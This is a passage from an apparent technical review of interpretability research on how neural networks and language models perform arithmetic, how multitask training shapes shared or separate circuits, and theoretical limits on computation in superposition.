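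Their plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under divisors that share no factors. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder are evenly spaced and form a set called a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no divisors between 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues propose that neurons instead use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's own circle.

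For example, with a modulus of 7, suppose three neurons each respond to answers near 2 on the circle for a different frequency. The neuron at frequency 1 is active for 1, 2 and 3, the neuron at frequency 2 for 2, 5 and 6, and the neuron at frequency 3 for 0, 2 and 4, so 2 is the only answer that activates all three.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network uses m random frequencies for a modulus of n, then the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

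m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here m is also the highest possible score, so δ is the margin as a share of m. For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and a margin of a tenth (δ = 0.1), the formula gives m > 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 only raises the number to eight. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on very different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs.

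They also tested the description directly, in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, by replacing neurons with fitted sine waves. In most settings, the networks stayed accurate. Neurons in the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave. An MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding did not fit the logarithmic pattern, because it learned every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding a layer or an embedding reduced this to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

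Their result makes the networks look more alike when they are described more abstractly than at the circuit level. Two networks can follow the same plan but need different circuit diagrams if one multiplies with the help of attention and the other takes absolute values in its MLP. A network can also do its adding in one place when its task involves slightly more than addition. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model trained on a compositional arithmetic task formed almost exactly the predicted cosine waves in its second MLP layer. Problems with the same underlying sum in different formats produced similar patterns, which suggests that one part of the model did the adding for all of them.

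### Helices in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The addition was not modular, and every operand and answer was a single token.

GPT-J's internal representation of a number, taken after its first layer, repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10 as the number increased. It also had a component with a period of 100 and another that rose roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these into a shape they call a generalised helix:

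h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here h(a) is the activation at the number a, and C is a matrix that maps the nine values into the model's residual stream. Each period represents a different property of the number. In 47 + 36, the period-10 circle adds the units digits 7 and 6 to get 3, and the period-2 circle adds an odd number and an even number to get an odd number. The period-100 circle puts the answer near 83, and the straight-line component can distinguish 83 from 183.

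To test whether the model uses this shape, they patched the helix for the original first number into a run with a different one, and compared the rise in the original answer's logit with the rise from patching in the true activation. As a baseline they used the activation's nine largest principal components, which are the directions along which it varies most. The table gives the largest effect at any layer:

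| Task | True activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation, so addition depends on it. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The results are weaker for division, multiplication and the equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that those tasks may involve other structure.

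Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Patching 20 of the 448 heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP blocks gave 95%. With 1% of the neurons (4,587) intact and the rest set to their average values, GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts. When they then replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves of the same four periods, the model kept about 75% of its performance with the true inputs.

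Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that creates the helix for a + b, though they suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities from the small network. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suggest that the cause is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. They also say that a model may combine the Clock with other methods.

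### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They reached a different conclusion, that the models combine many simple rules, each of which applies to some inputs, rather than following a general algorithm or memorising the answers.

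They found a circuit with activation patching, using prompts that the models answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, it consists of most of the MLP blocks and a few attention heads, which copy the operands and the operator to the last position. Its faithfulness, averaged over the four operations, was 0.96. To measure this, they replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages over arithmetic prompts, which could still indicate that the prompt was an arithmetic problem.

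The circuit contains most of the model's MLP blocks, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for a smaller set of neurons inside them. Keeping 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, about 1.5% of each layer, was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone. They therefore analysed each operation as a separate circuit at the neuron level, although their circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks covers all four operations.

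Many of these neurons follow recognisable rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range. The correct answer's logit gets small increases from many neurons, and no single neuron determines the answer.

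An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the rule should cover. This percentage does not measure how much of the behaviour the rules explain. The researchers chose the types of rule by inspecting the neurons, and they warn that human ideas about what a rule looks like may have shaped the result.

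The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts its rule covers by 29% on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. For each prompt, the researchers also removed neurons from every type that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons of other types. The neurons that matter for addition therefore vary with the numbers in the problem, even though the model uses the same circuit of heads and MLP blocks for all of them.

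A neuron may also fail to follow its rule for some operands. For example, one that should respond to every even first operand may not respond to 226. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer.

They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, an average of 79% of the rules' contribution to accuracy came from neurons that would still follow the same rules at the end of training. They found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced, though such a change could have happened before step 23,000. In Nanda's network, by contrast, a trigonometric solution replaced a memorised one.

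### Do the two accounts conflict?

The algorithmic and heuristic accounts overlap more than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests by presenting them as opposing views. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use periodic features of numbers, and their only objection is that these features are part of a larger mechanism. Many of the heuristic rules they describe are also periodic. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 3 follows waves with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to a range of answers could be following a slower wave that passes the neuron's threshold only inside that range.

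The same neuron can therefore fit both descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its input, a wave, while Nikankin and colleagues describe its effect, which is to favour certain answers under certain conditions. The two accounts differ on how the neurons work together. In the Clock account, they jointly compute the position of a + b on each circle, using the same calculation for every pair of numbers. If the neurons are a bag of rules, each contributes independently.

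In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary addition and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. They used a method that learns which small subspace of the residual stream carries a given piece of information, and found that the model combines the two inputs in the MLP block of layer 18. Only 28 of that block's neurons, about 0.2%, write strongly to the subspace that holds the sum. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

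These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron adds a vector in its own direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the inputs, and the sum of these vectors points to the right answer on that group's circle. The two neurons with a period of 2 respond to odd and even sums. Without them, the model's probability spread to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. So the neurons look like separate rules individually, but together they compute an angle, as the Clock account predicts.

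The study also suggests how a language model might do the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through one half of the gated MLP and the other input through the other half, and the MLP then multiplies the two readings. But for plain addition, all 28 neurons read both inputs through both halves, so this explanation does not cover the original task.

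These findings come from a single layer in one model. The other layers ran normally in the ablations, so the 28 neurons are not a complete circuit for addition. Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answer by moving the sum to a new position on the circles, but only after making the representation ten times larger than usual. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. Nikankin's evidence also covers multiplication and division, for which the helix fits less well. The evidence so far best supports the view that the models represent sums on circles and that many imperfect neurons compute them and read them out.

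Other work fits this reading. *Close enough?* (2026) reports Štefánik and colleagues' finding that a model's arithmetic accuracy depended on how closely its output representation followed the expected waves. A representation that followed them less closely would give the right answer a smaller advantage. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons contributed less to the right answer on problems the model got wrong. *Close enough?* also reports Baeumel and colleagues' finding that models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, even when they store a three-digit number as one token.

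### What carried over from the small networks

Of the findings from small trained networks, the representation of numbers carried over best to language models. Like the one-layer network Nanda and colleagues studied, language models place numbers on circles, use several periods at once, and have groups of neurons that each specialise in one period. They also seem to add by combining positions on those circles.

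The small networks add in the modulus of their task, while the language models' periods follow the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues tested this on questions with their own modulus. Six months after August is month 14, which is February, and a network trained only on months could add directly on a circle of 12. Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert this to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the number, such as 14 for the August question, and never with a month. On questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the same method recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly and failed only at the conversion.

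The questions about months, weekdays and hours also share their adding neurons with arithmetic. Apart from one neuron for hours, every layer 18 neuron that writes strongly to the sum in one of those tasks is one of the 28 addition neurons. A researcher who began with the question about August could call these neurons part of a month circuit, and one who began with 6 + 8 would call them part of an addition circuit, but ablating them does the same harm in either case. How much the neurons matter for tasks without numbers is a separate question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which ablating arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

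The compact circuit did not carry over to language models either. Nanda's network has one layer, and almost all of its output follows from five frequencies. In the language models, addition needs thousands of neurons in many layers, and no one has yet replaced the whole calculation with formulas, as Nanda and colleagues did for their small network.

Language models may add differently from small trained networks because they perform many tasks, but they also add larger numbers, have more layers and split text into different tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such choices affect how models represent numbers even when they are trained only on addition. When a number takes up several tokens, the model has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, and circular representations form. When every number is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circular representations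 form depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The paper also finds that language models with similar representations of numbers can still differ fundamentally in how those representations are structured. Finding circular representations in two networks is therefore weak evidence that both add in the same way, unless ablation or patching shows that both networks use them.

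## Experiments that vary the number of tasks

The comparisons so far could not separate the effect of extra tasks from the other differences between small networks and language models. Several of the studies below train one architecture on two to five tasks and examine what the tasks share, though none starts with one task and adds others one at a time. What the tasks share depends heavily on how the researchers trained the networks.

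Earlier work used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward in their hidden units. *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) looked at clusters of units in these networks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) reported that different tasks reuse the same patterns of activity over time. Networks that perform many tasks can therefore contain both separate groups of units and shared computations.

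### One task at a time or several at once

In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) distinguish multi-task learning, which is training one network on several tasks, from multitasking, which is performing several tasks in a single pass through the network. They argue that the two favour opposite kinds of internal organisation.

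They define a task as a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output. In their example, a simulated drone receives GPS coordinates and a camera image and reports either a location in the image or a type of object, which makes four possible tasks. At one extreme, tasks that read the same input share a hidden representation, so the network needs one for GPS coordinates and one for images. At the other extreme, each task has its own representation, so the network needs four.

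Suppose the drone has to turn GPS coordinates into a location and an image into an object type at the same time. With shared codes, the GPS code also feeds the object output, and the image code also feeds the location output. The network therefore performs the other two tasks as well, and their results interfere with the correct outputs. Four separate codes remove this interference, but learning takes longer because what the network learns for one task doesn't help with another.

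A network trained on one task at a time tends to share representations between tasks, because cross-talk never causes an error. When it is trained on several tasks at once, cross-talk does cause errors, and training separates the representations to reduce them. Musslick and colleagues showed this earlier in networks with one hidden layer, and Ravi and colleagues report the same trade-off in deeper networks that process images. They suggest the trade-off may also explain why people can talk while walking but can't do two mental sums at once.

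This comparison varies the training schedule but keeps the set of tasks the same. It is only a rough guide to language models. A language model continues one text at a time, which on this account should favour sharing. But a single prediction can require several computations at once, such as tracking grammar while recalling a fact, and a language model has no separate input that identifies the current task.

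Learning many tasks doesn't itself require separate parts. Researchers once expected unrelated tasks to interfere badly in a single network. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, proved that wide two-layer networks can learn many unrelated tasks together with ordinary training. Their network receives an input x and a code c that identifies the task, and has to learn the combined function

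g(c, x) = I₁(c)·f₁(x) + … + Iₖ(c)·fₖ(x)

Here fᵢ is the function for task i, and Iᵢ(c) is 1 if the code belongs to task i and 0 otherwise. If the codes are far enough apart, the network needs roughly as much data as the separate tasks combined. Other ways of coding the tasks require more data. If the network has to follow a tree of h yes-or-no choices among d code attributes, the data needed grows roughly as dʰ, although the tree distinguishes only 2ʰ tasks.

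Agarwala and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of learning can't by itself explain why brains have specialised regions, if brains learn in a similar way. Their result concerns whether a network can learn the tasks. It doesn't determine whether the tasks share units, because a network could compute the sum above with separate units for each task or with the same units for all. Where researchers do find separate parts, something else about the training probably caused the separation.

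### Mixtures of arithmetic operations

Modular arithmetic allows a more direct comparison, because researchers know a good deal about networks trained on one operation. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials modulo 97, using a single operation for some networks and a mixture for others. Each input was a number, a symbol for the operation and a second number, and the same output layer produced the answer for every operation. Training normally used 30% of all pairs of numbers, and they averaged results over three random seeds.

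The networks trained on a single operation represented numbers differently depending on the operation. Those trained on addition relied on a few frequencies, as did the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, while those trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, mostly through their cosines. Furuta and colleagues tracked these differences with two measures. Frequency density is the share of sine and cosine components that are at least half as strong as the strongest. The coefficient ratio divides the weaker of the sine and cosine by the stronger at each frequency (0.25 for a cosine of strength 4 and a sine of strength 1) and averages the results. During training, density fell and the ratio stayed high for addition, while density stayed high and the ratio fell for multiplication. Both fell for ab + b, which combines the two operations.

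The researchers also transplanted parts from one network to another. Freezing the embedding from a network trained on addition and training the rest on subtraction sped up learning, and vice versa. The embedding from multiplication hindered learning of both operations, and their embeddings hindered learning of multiplication. With small training sets, however, attention and MLP weights from addition sped up learning of multiplication, and those from multiplication sped up learning of addition. This suggests that the two operations need different representations of numbers but can use a similar computation.

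Frozen attention and MLP weights transplanted from a subtraction network did not work well even in a new network learning subtraction. A failed transplant between two operations therefore doesn't prove that they need different mechanisms.

Furuta and colleagues then trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. It learned all three, but it needed to train on more than the 30% of pairs that had been enough for each operation alone. Its accuracy rose more slowly on multiplication than on the other two. Its weights had both the few strong frequencies typical of addition and the cosines at every frequency that are typical of multiplication. Addition and subtraction also produced the same pattern of frequencies in the logits, although networks trained on them separately had produced quite different patterns. Training on the tasks together therefore changed how the network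 performed at least one of them.

Some mixtures made a hard task easier. With 30% of the pairs, a network trained only on a² + ab + b² failed to generalise, and it needed 80% to succeed. Training it together with a² + b² and (a + b)² helped it to generalise. A possible reason is that the hard polynomial is the average of the other two:

((a² + b²) + (a + b)²) / 2 = a² + ab + b²

Furuta and colleagues conclude only that the three tasks probably need the same representations. It is not known whether the network uses this identity. Mixing easy and hard cubic polynomials raised accuracy but did not make it perfect.

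This study includes the single-task control that the comparison needs, with the same architecture throughout. It compares the frequencies in the weights and how well parts transfer, but it doesn't ablate the neurons that addition uses in the mixed network to see whether performance on multiplication drops. The setup resembles a language model in that a token in the input identifies the task and all tasks share an output layer. But the network has a single layer, and its tasks are much more alike than most of a language model's tasks.

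### Two and three tasks in one transformer

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on pairs of numbers from 0 to 96. All tasks share the transformer's layers, called the trunk, but each task has its own output layer. The two-task version computes the sum and the product modulo 97, and the three-task version also computes x² + y² modulo 97. Given 10 and 20, the three-task network should return 30, 6 and 15 in a single pass. The network had a little over 300,000 parameters and was trained on half of all pairs.

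Xu trained networks at six strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 1, with three seeds for each. Networks without weight decay memorised the training pairs but never generalised, as often happens with a single task. The two-task networks reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs after about 13,000 steps at strength 1 and about 98,000 steps at strength 0.1.

Xu reports that the three-task networks learned multiplication first, then the sum of squares, then addition, and suggests this is because the sum of squares shares some multiplicative structure with the product. All three seeds followed this order at weight decay 1, but only 3 of the 12 networks with weaker weight decay did. In the other nine, tasks tied or were learned in a different order. Multiplication came first or tied for first in 14 of the 15 networks, so that finding is more reliable than the full order.

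In the two-task networks, the lead was only about 200 steps out of 13,000 at weight decay 1. At weight decay 0.1, addition came first by 866 steps on average, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's statement that addition led in only one run, by 100 steps.

Xu also gives results for networks trained on one task, so this study comes closest of these to adding tasks one by one. The table shows the results at weight decay 1. The last column gives the share of the variation in attention weights during training that lies along the first principal component.

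| Tasks trained together | Steps until addition generalised | Variation along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Addition alone | 2,500–3,100 | 70–94% (range over single tasks) |
| Addition and multiplication | about 9,700–16,100 | 55–77% |
| Addition, multiplication and sum of squares | 13,900–30,500 | 49–65% |

Addition took longer to learn as the number of tasks rose, and the weights moved in more varied directions. The comparison with a single task is less reliable than it looks, because Xu describes the architecture and training settings only for the networks with two and three tasks. More importantly, both measures describe the whole network, so they don't show whether the neurons that perform addition when it is the only task still perform it when other tasks are added.

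Xu describes the trained networks as containing a "compact superposition subspace", which refers to the path that the weights take during training. Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" in a different sense, for a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions. Xu saved the weights regularly, subtracted the starting weights and found the principal directions of the path. Xu then rebuilt the final network from the starting weights and only the strongest few directions, and counted how many directions it took for every task to exceed 90% accuracy on unseen pairs.

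For one three-task network, accuracy was as follows:

| Directions kept | Addition | Multiplication | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 72.5% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Five directions were enough here, out of more than 300,000 parameters. Averaged over seeds, the number was 4 to 7 for three tasks and 5 to 9 for two. Xu concludes that several algorithms overlap in the same small space and that a third task packs them more tightly. The evidence for tighter packing is mixed, since the three-task networks needed more directions than the two-task networks at weight decay 0.3. A later passage gives the opposite trend, from about five directions for two tasks to about seven for three.

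This number also has a more basic problem as a measure of sharing. The difference between the starting and final weights is a single direction, and moving along it by the right amount recovers the whole network, whether the tasks share every neuron or use completely different ones. Needing only a few principal directions therefore shows that the training path was simple, but shows little about how the network is divided among the tasks.

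Xu argues that the network keeps its tasks apart "via geometric separation rather than superposition". The main evidence is that the weight vectors of the tasks' output layers are nearly orthogonal, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.08. But each output layer has over 12,000 weights, and two random vectors of that length would also be nearly orthogonal. The similarities stayed near zero throughout training, so they don't show that training pushed the tasks apart. They also describe only the output layers, and the trunk could still use the same neurons for all the tasks.

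The compression tests address more directly whether these networks contain small circuits. After training a two-task network, Xu kept the largest half of the weight changes and reset the rest. Accuracy fell to chance, even though the kept changes made up 99.3% of the total squared change. A small set of heavily changed weights therefore isn't sufficient for either task. Xu didn't look for a separate set of weights for each task or test whether damage to one task spares the other.

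### Five rules and a sparsity penalty

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, did look for a separate set of weights for each task. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 units to apply five rules to a pair of numbers a and b:

- a + b
- ab
- a²
- b²
- a(a + b)

Each number is seven bits long, and each answer keeps only the last seven bits. The network computes all five answers in one pass and writes each to its own block of output units. The researchers repeated each main experiment with 30 independently trained networks.

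They also added an L1 penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. An L2 penalty uses squared values, so its push toward zero weakens as a weight shrinks. The L1 penalty pushes at the same rate whatever the weight's size, which drives unneeded weights to zero. The architecture did not assign any hidden units to particular rules.

To find the weights that matter for a rule, Shi and colleagues set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much the rule's output changed. In every layer, they selected the quarter of weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero. They then set all the unselected weights to zero and tested the remaining network on all five rules. They call the selected weights a functional token, which is equivalent to a circuit made of individual weights.

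The circuits kept most of the network's accuracy on their own rules and did worse on the others. They were much smaller when the penalty was strong. Without a penalty, a circuit contained nearly a quarter of the weights because of the selection rule alone, and still failed to reproduce its task fully.

The researchers used a modularity score to measure how far the selected weights specialise. For each weight, take the share of its importance that belongs to each rule, square the five shares and add them to get φ. Then rescale the result:

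z = (φ − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters equally for all five rules has φ = 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, so its score is 0. A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1. A weight that matters equally for two rules has φ = 0.5 and scores 0.375. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

Without the penalty, the median scores after 5,000 epochs were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. At strength 5 (a coefficient of 1 in the training loss), the third layer's score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 epochs to 0.88 after 5,000. A strength of 10 gave 0.87. The second layer's score rose less and then levelled off, while the first layer remained only weakly specialised. The network therefore kept shared computation near its input and developed separate weights for separate rules near its output.

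Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers all work on the same input and can keep features that several rules need, while later layers transform these features until the rules are easier to separate. The separate output blocks might also encourage specialisation near the output, but they can't be the only cause, since the network without a penalty had the same blocks and its third layer was no more specialised than its first. Switching to an L2 penalty of the same strength produced larger circuits that were less accurate on their own rules, and the deeper layers were less specialised. This may help explain why Xu could not reduce the trained networks to a small set of weights. Xu used weight decay, which shrinks weights much as an L2 penalty does, although the tasks and architectures also differed.

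To measure how separate the circuits are, Shi and colleagues subtracted each circuit's average relative accuracy on the four other rules from its relative accuracy on its own. Relative accuracy is the share of the full network's accuracy that remains when everything outside the circuit is removed. In an experiment that gave one rule five times the usual weight in the loss, the difference was about 0.16 to 0.19 when the emphasised rule was ab or a(a + b), and much smaller when it was a² or b². These differences may look modest because accuracy counts individual bits, and even guessing gets many bits right. Shi and colleagues did not measure the specificity gap, which would require removing one rule's circuit from the full network and comparing the damage across rules.

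The same experiment showed that emphasising a task does not necessarily give it a larger share of the network at the expense of others. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved all five rules. Emphasising a² or b² improved the chosen rule but harmed the others on average, and emphasising addition made both addition and the other rules worse.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the circuits could be combined to reach a known answer by a new route. They used the addition circuit to compute a + b, rounded its outputs to bits, and fed these bits with a into the multiplication circuit. For a = 5 and b = 3, this gives 5 + 3 = 8, then 8 × 5 = 40. They also computed a² and ab and passed both to the addition circuit, which gives 25 + 15 = 40. Neither route involved further training. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b).

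This is good evidence that each circuit computes a reusable function, because the second circuit receives inputs that another circuit produced. It does not show that the original network calculates a(a + b) by combining these circuits, since each circuit runs as a complete network from input to output and the researchers connect the outputs to new inputs by hand. The recombination also worked without a penalty, but the circuits were much larger. Some full networks got as few as 78% of the bits right on this rule, so matching them is easier than it sounds.

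Circuits also performed better on their own rules than on others in networks trained on logical operations such as AND and OR, in networks that read pairs of handwritten digits, and in a small transformer with two attention blocks. How well they performed on the other rules varied between task families, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how much the rules have in common. The analysis of specialisation by depth covers only the MLPs.

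This study uses single-task networks only to compare accuracy. In a separate experiment with shorter training, the researchers trained three networks on all five rules and 15 networks on one rule each. Average accuracy was 76% for the joint networks and 87% for the single-task networks. The researchers did not compare the networks' weights, so they can't say how the addition circuit in a five-task network differs from the one that forms when addition is the only task.

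The result is limited evidence about language models. Shi and colleagues defined the rules in advance and gave each its own output units, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether similar circuits would appear if the tasks were implicit. Language models have no predefined tasks and use one output vocabulary for everything. Ordinary weight decay also does not have the effect of an L1 penalty, so the specialised weights in these networks are no reason to expect them in a language model trained in the usual way. A later section discusses language models trained with sparse weights.

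### What adding tasks one by one would require

Furuta and colleagues compare tasks alone and in mixtures, Xu compares one, two and three tasks, and Shi and colleagues compare one with five. None of them tracks the components that perform one task as other tasks are added. Addition modulo a prime would be a natural starting point, because the algorithm that single-task networks learn for it is well understood. A researcher could identify the neurons for each frequency in a network trained only on addition, then repeat the training with multiplication included and test whether the same kinds of neurons form and whether removing them also harms multiplication.

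The results above show why this would be difficult to do fairly. A network with more tasks may need more training data, as in the mixtures of operations, or many more training steps, as in the shared-trunk transformers. If the researcher keeps both fixed, the network with more tasks may be less accurate, like the joint networks that scored 76% against 87%. A difference between the circuits might then reflect incomplete learning rather than sharing. If the researcher instead trains every network to the same accuracy, the data or the training time will differ as well as the number of tasks.

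Random variation is another difficulty, because networks trained on the same task can differ in the size of their circuits and even in their algorithm, as He and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues found. An experiment would therefore need many networks for each set of tasks to separate the effect of adding a task from this variation.

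## Theory: how many separate circuits can share the same neurons

The networks in the last section learned at most five tasks, too few to show how many circuits one network could hold. Other researchers have designed weights that make many unrelated circuits run on the same neurons. They study computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied how networks store features in superposition. Computation is harder because the network must also use the stored features without them corrupting each other.

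### Many ANDs from a few neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of N features, each either on (1) or off (0). Its neurons use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. One neuron can compute the AND of features a and b as ReLU(a + b − 1), but with one neuron per pair, a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons.

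Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 from the total, so the neuron is active whenever at least two of its features are on. To read off the AND of A and B, one averages the neurons that happen to connect to both. Suppose there are ten of these, and one of the ten also connects to C:

- If A and B are on, all ten neurons output 1 and the average is 1.
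- If only A is on, all ten output 0.
- If A and C are on, the neuron connected to all three outputs 1. The average is 0.1, although the right answer is 0.

Each neuron serves many pairs, and the averaging keeps the errors small as long as few features are on at once. With n neurons and N features, Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to each neuron with probability (log N)²/√n. Any given third feature connects to the same fraction of a pair's neurons, so the error shrinks as the layer widens. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log N. Their proof uses the eighth power, and for a million features the eighth power of the natural logarithm is about 1.3 billion. The result therefore describes how the number of neurons needed grows with N, but gives little indication of how far sharing reduces that number in a layer of ordinary size.

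If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer needs roughly √N neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives N^(2/3), which its theorem for deep circuits requires. In a deep circuit, small errors in one layer become inputs to the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that only reduce errors.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems that includes pairwise logic, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, because the number needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features. A layer can therefore store far more features than it can compute.

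The width that a network needs also depends on what counts as reliable. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed how wide a stored vector must be for the AND of every pair of features to be readable from it when k of N features are on. With the best weights and thresholds, and with log k much smaller than log N, about 2k log N dimensions make every output correct with high probability. Bringing the expected number of errors down to zero takes about 4k log N. The second width is larger because the ANDs share their inputs. If interference distorts the reading of feature A, many ANDs that involve A fail together, so errors are rare but come in bursts that raise the average. Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector and give every AND its own output unit, so a narrow vector doesn't mean that the outputs share neurons.

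### Packing whole circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea in 2024 from single ANDs to complete networks. Newgas (2025) cites their work in *Compressed Computation* as a different case of computation in superposition. The aim is to run T small networks that perform unrelated tasks inside one large network of the same depth. Each small network has m neurons per layer and a residual stream of d dimensions, while the large network has M neurons per layer and a residual stream of D dimensions. If every small network has its own neurons, M/m of them fit.

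To fit more, the construction gives each small network a randomly chosen d-dimensional part of the large residual stream. There is no room for all these parts to be at right angles, so reading one of them picks up a little of every other network that is active, at about √(d/D) of its strength. The construction also copies each small neuron onto several large ones, roughly log M of them, and reads its value as their average. One large neuron then hosts neurons from about T·m·log M/M small networks and collects the interference meant for all of them. If k small networks are active at once, the squared noise at a large neuron is roughly

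k × (d/D) × (T·m·log M/M)

The small networks can tolerate some noise but not much, so this number has to stay below a fixed level. Solving for T, and ignoring the logarithm and constants, gives

T ≈ MD/(kmd)

This is D/(kd) times the number of dedicated blocks, M/m. With D/d = 100, the formula allows 100 times as many circuits as dedicated blocks would if one small network is active at a time, but no more than dedicated blocks would if 100 are active at once.

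MD is proportional to the number of weights in a layer of the large network, and md to the number in a layer of a small one. The capacity therefore grows with the number of weights, whereas the capacity of dedicated blocks grows only with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit's limit is consistent with this, since they conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. A network also can't perform more independent operations than its weights can encode.

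### Noise that grows from layer to layer

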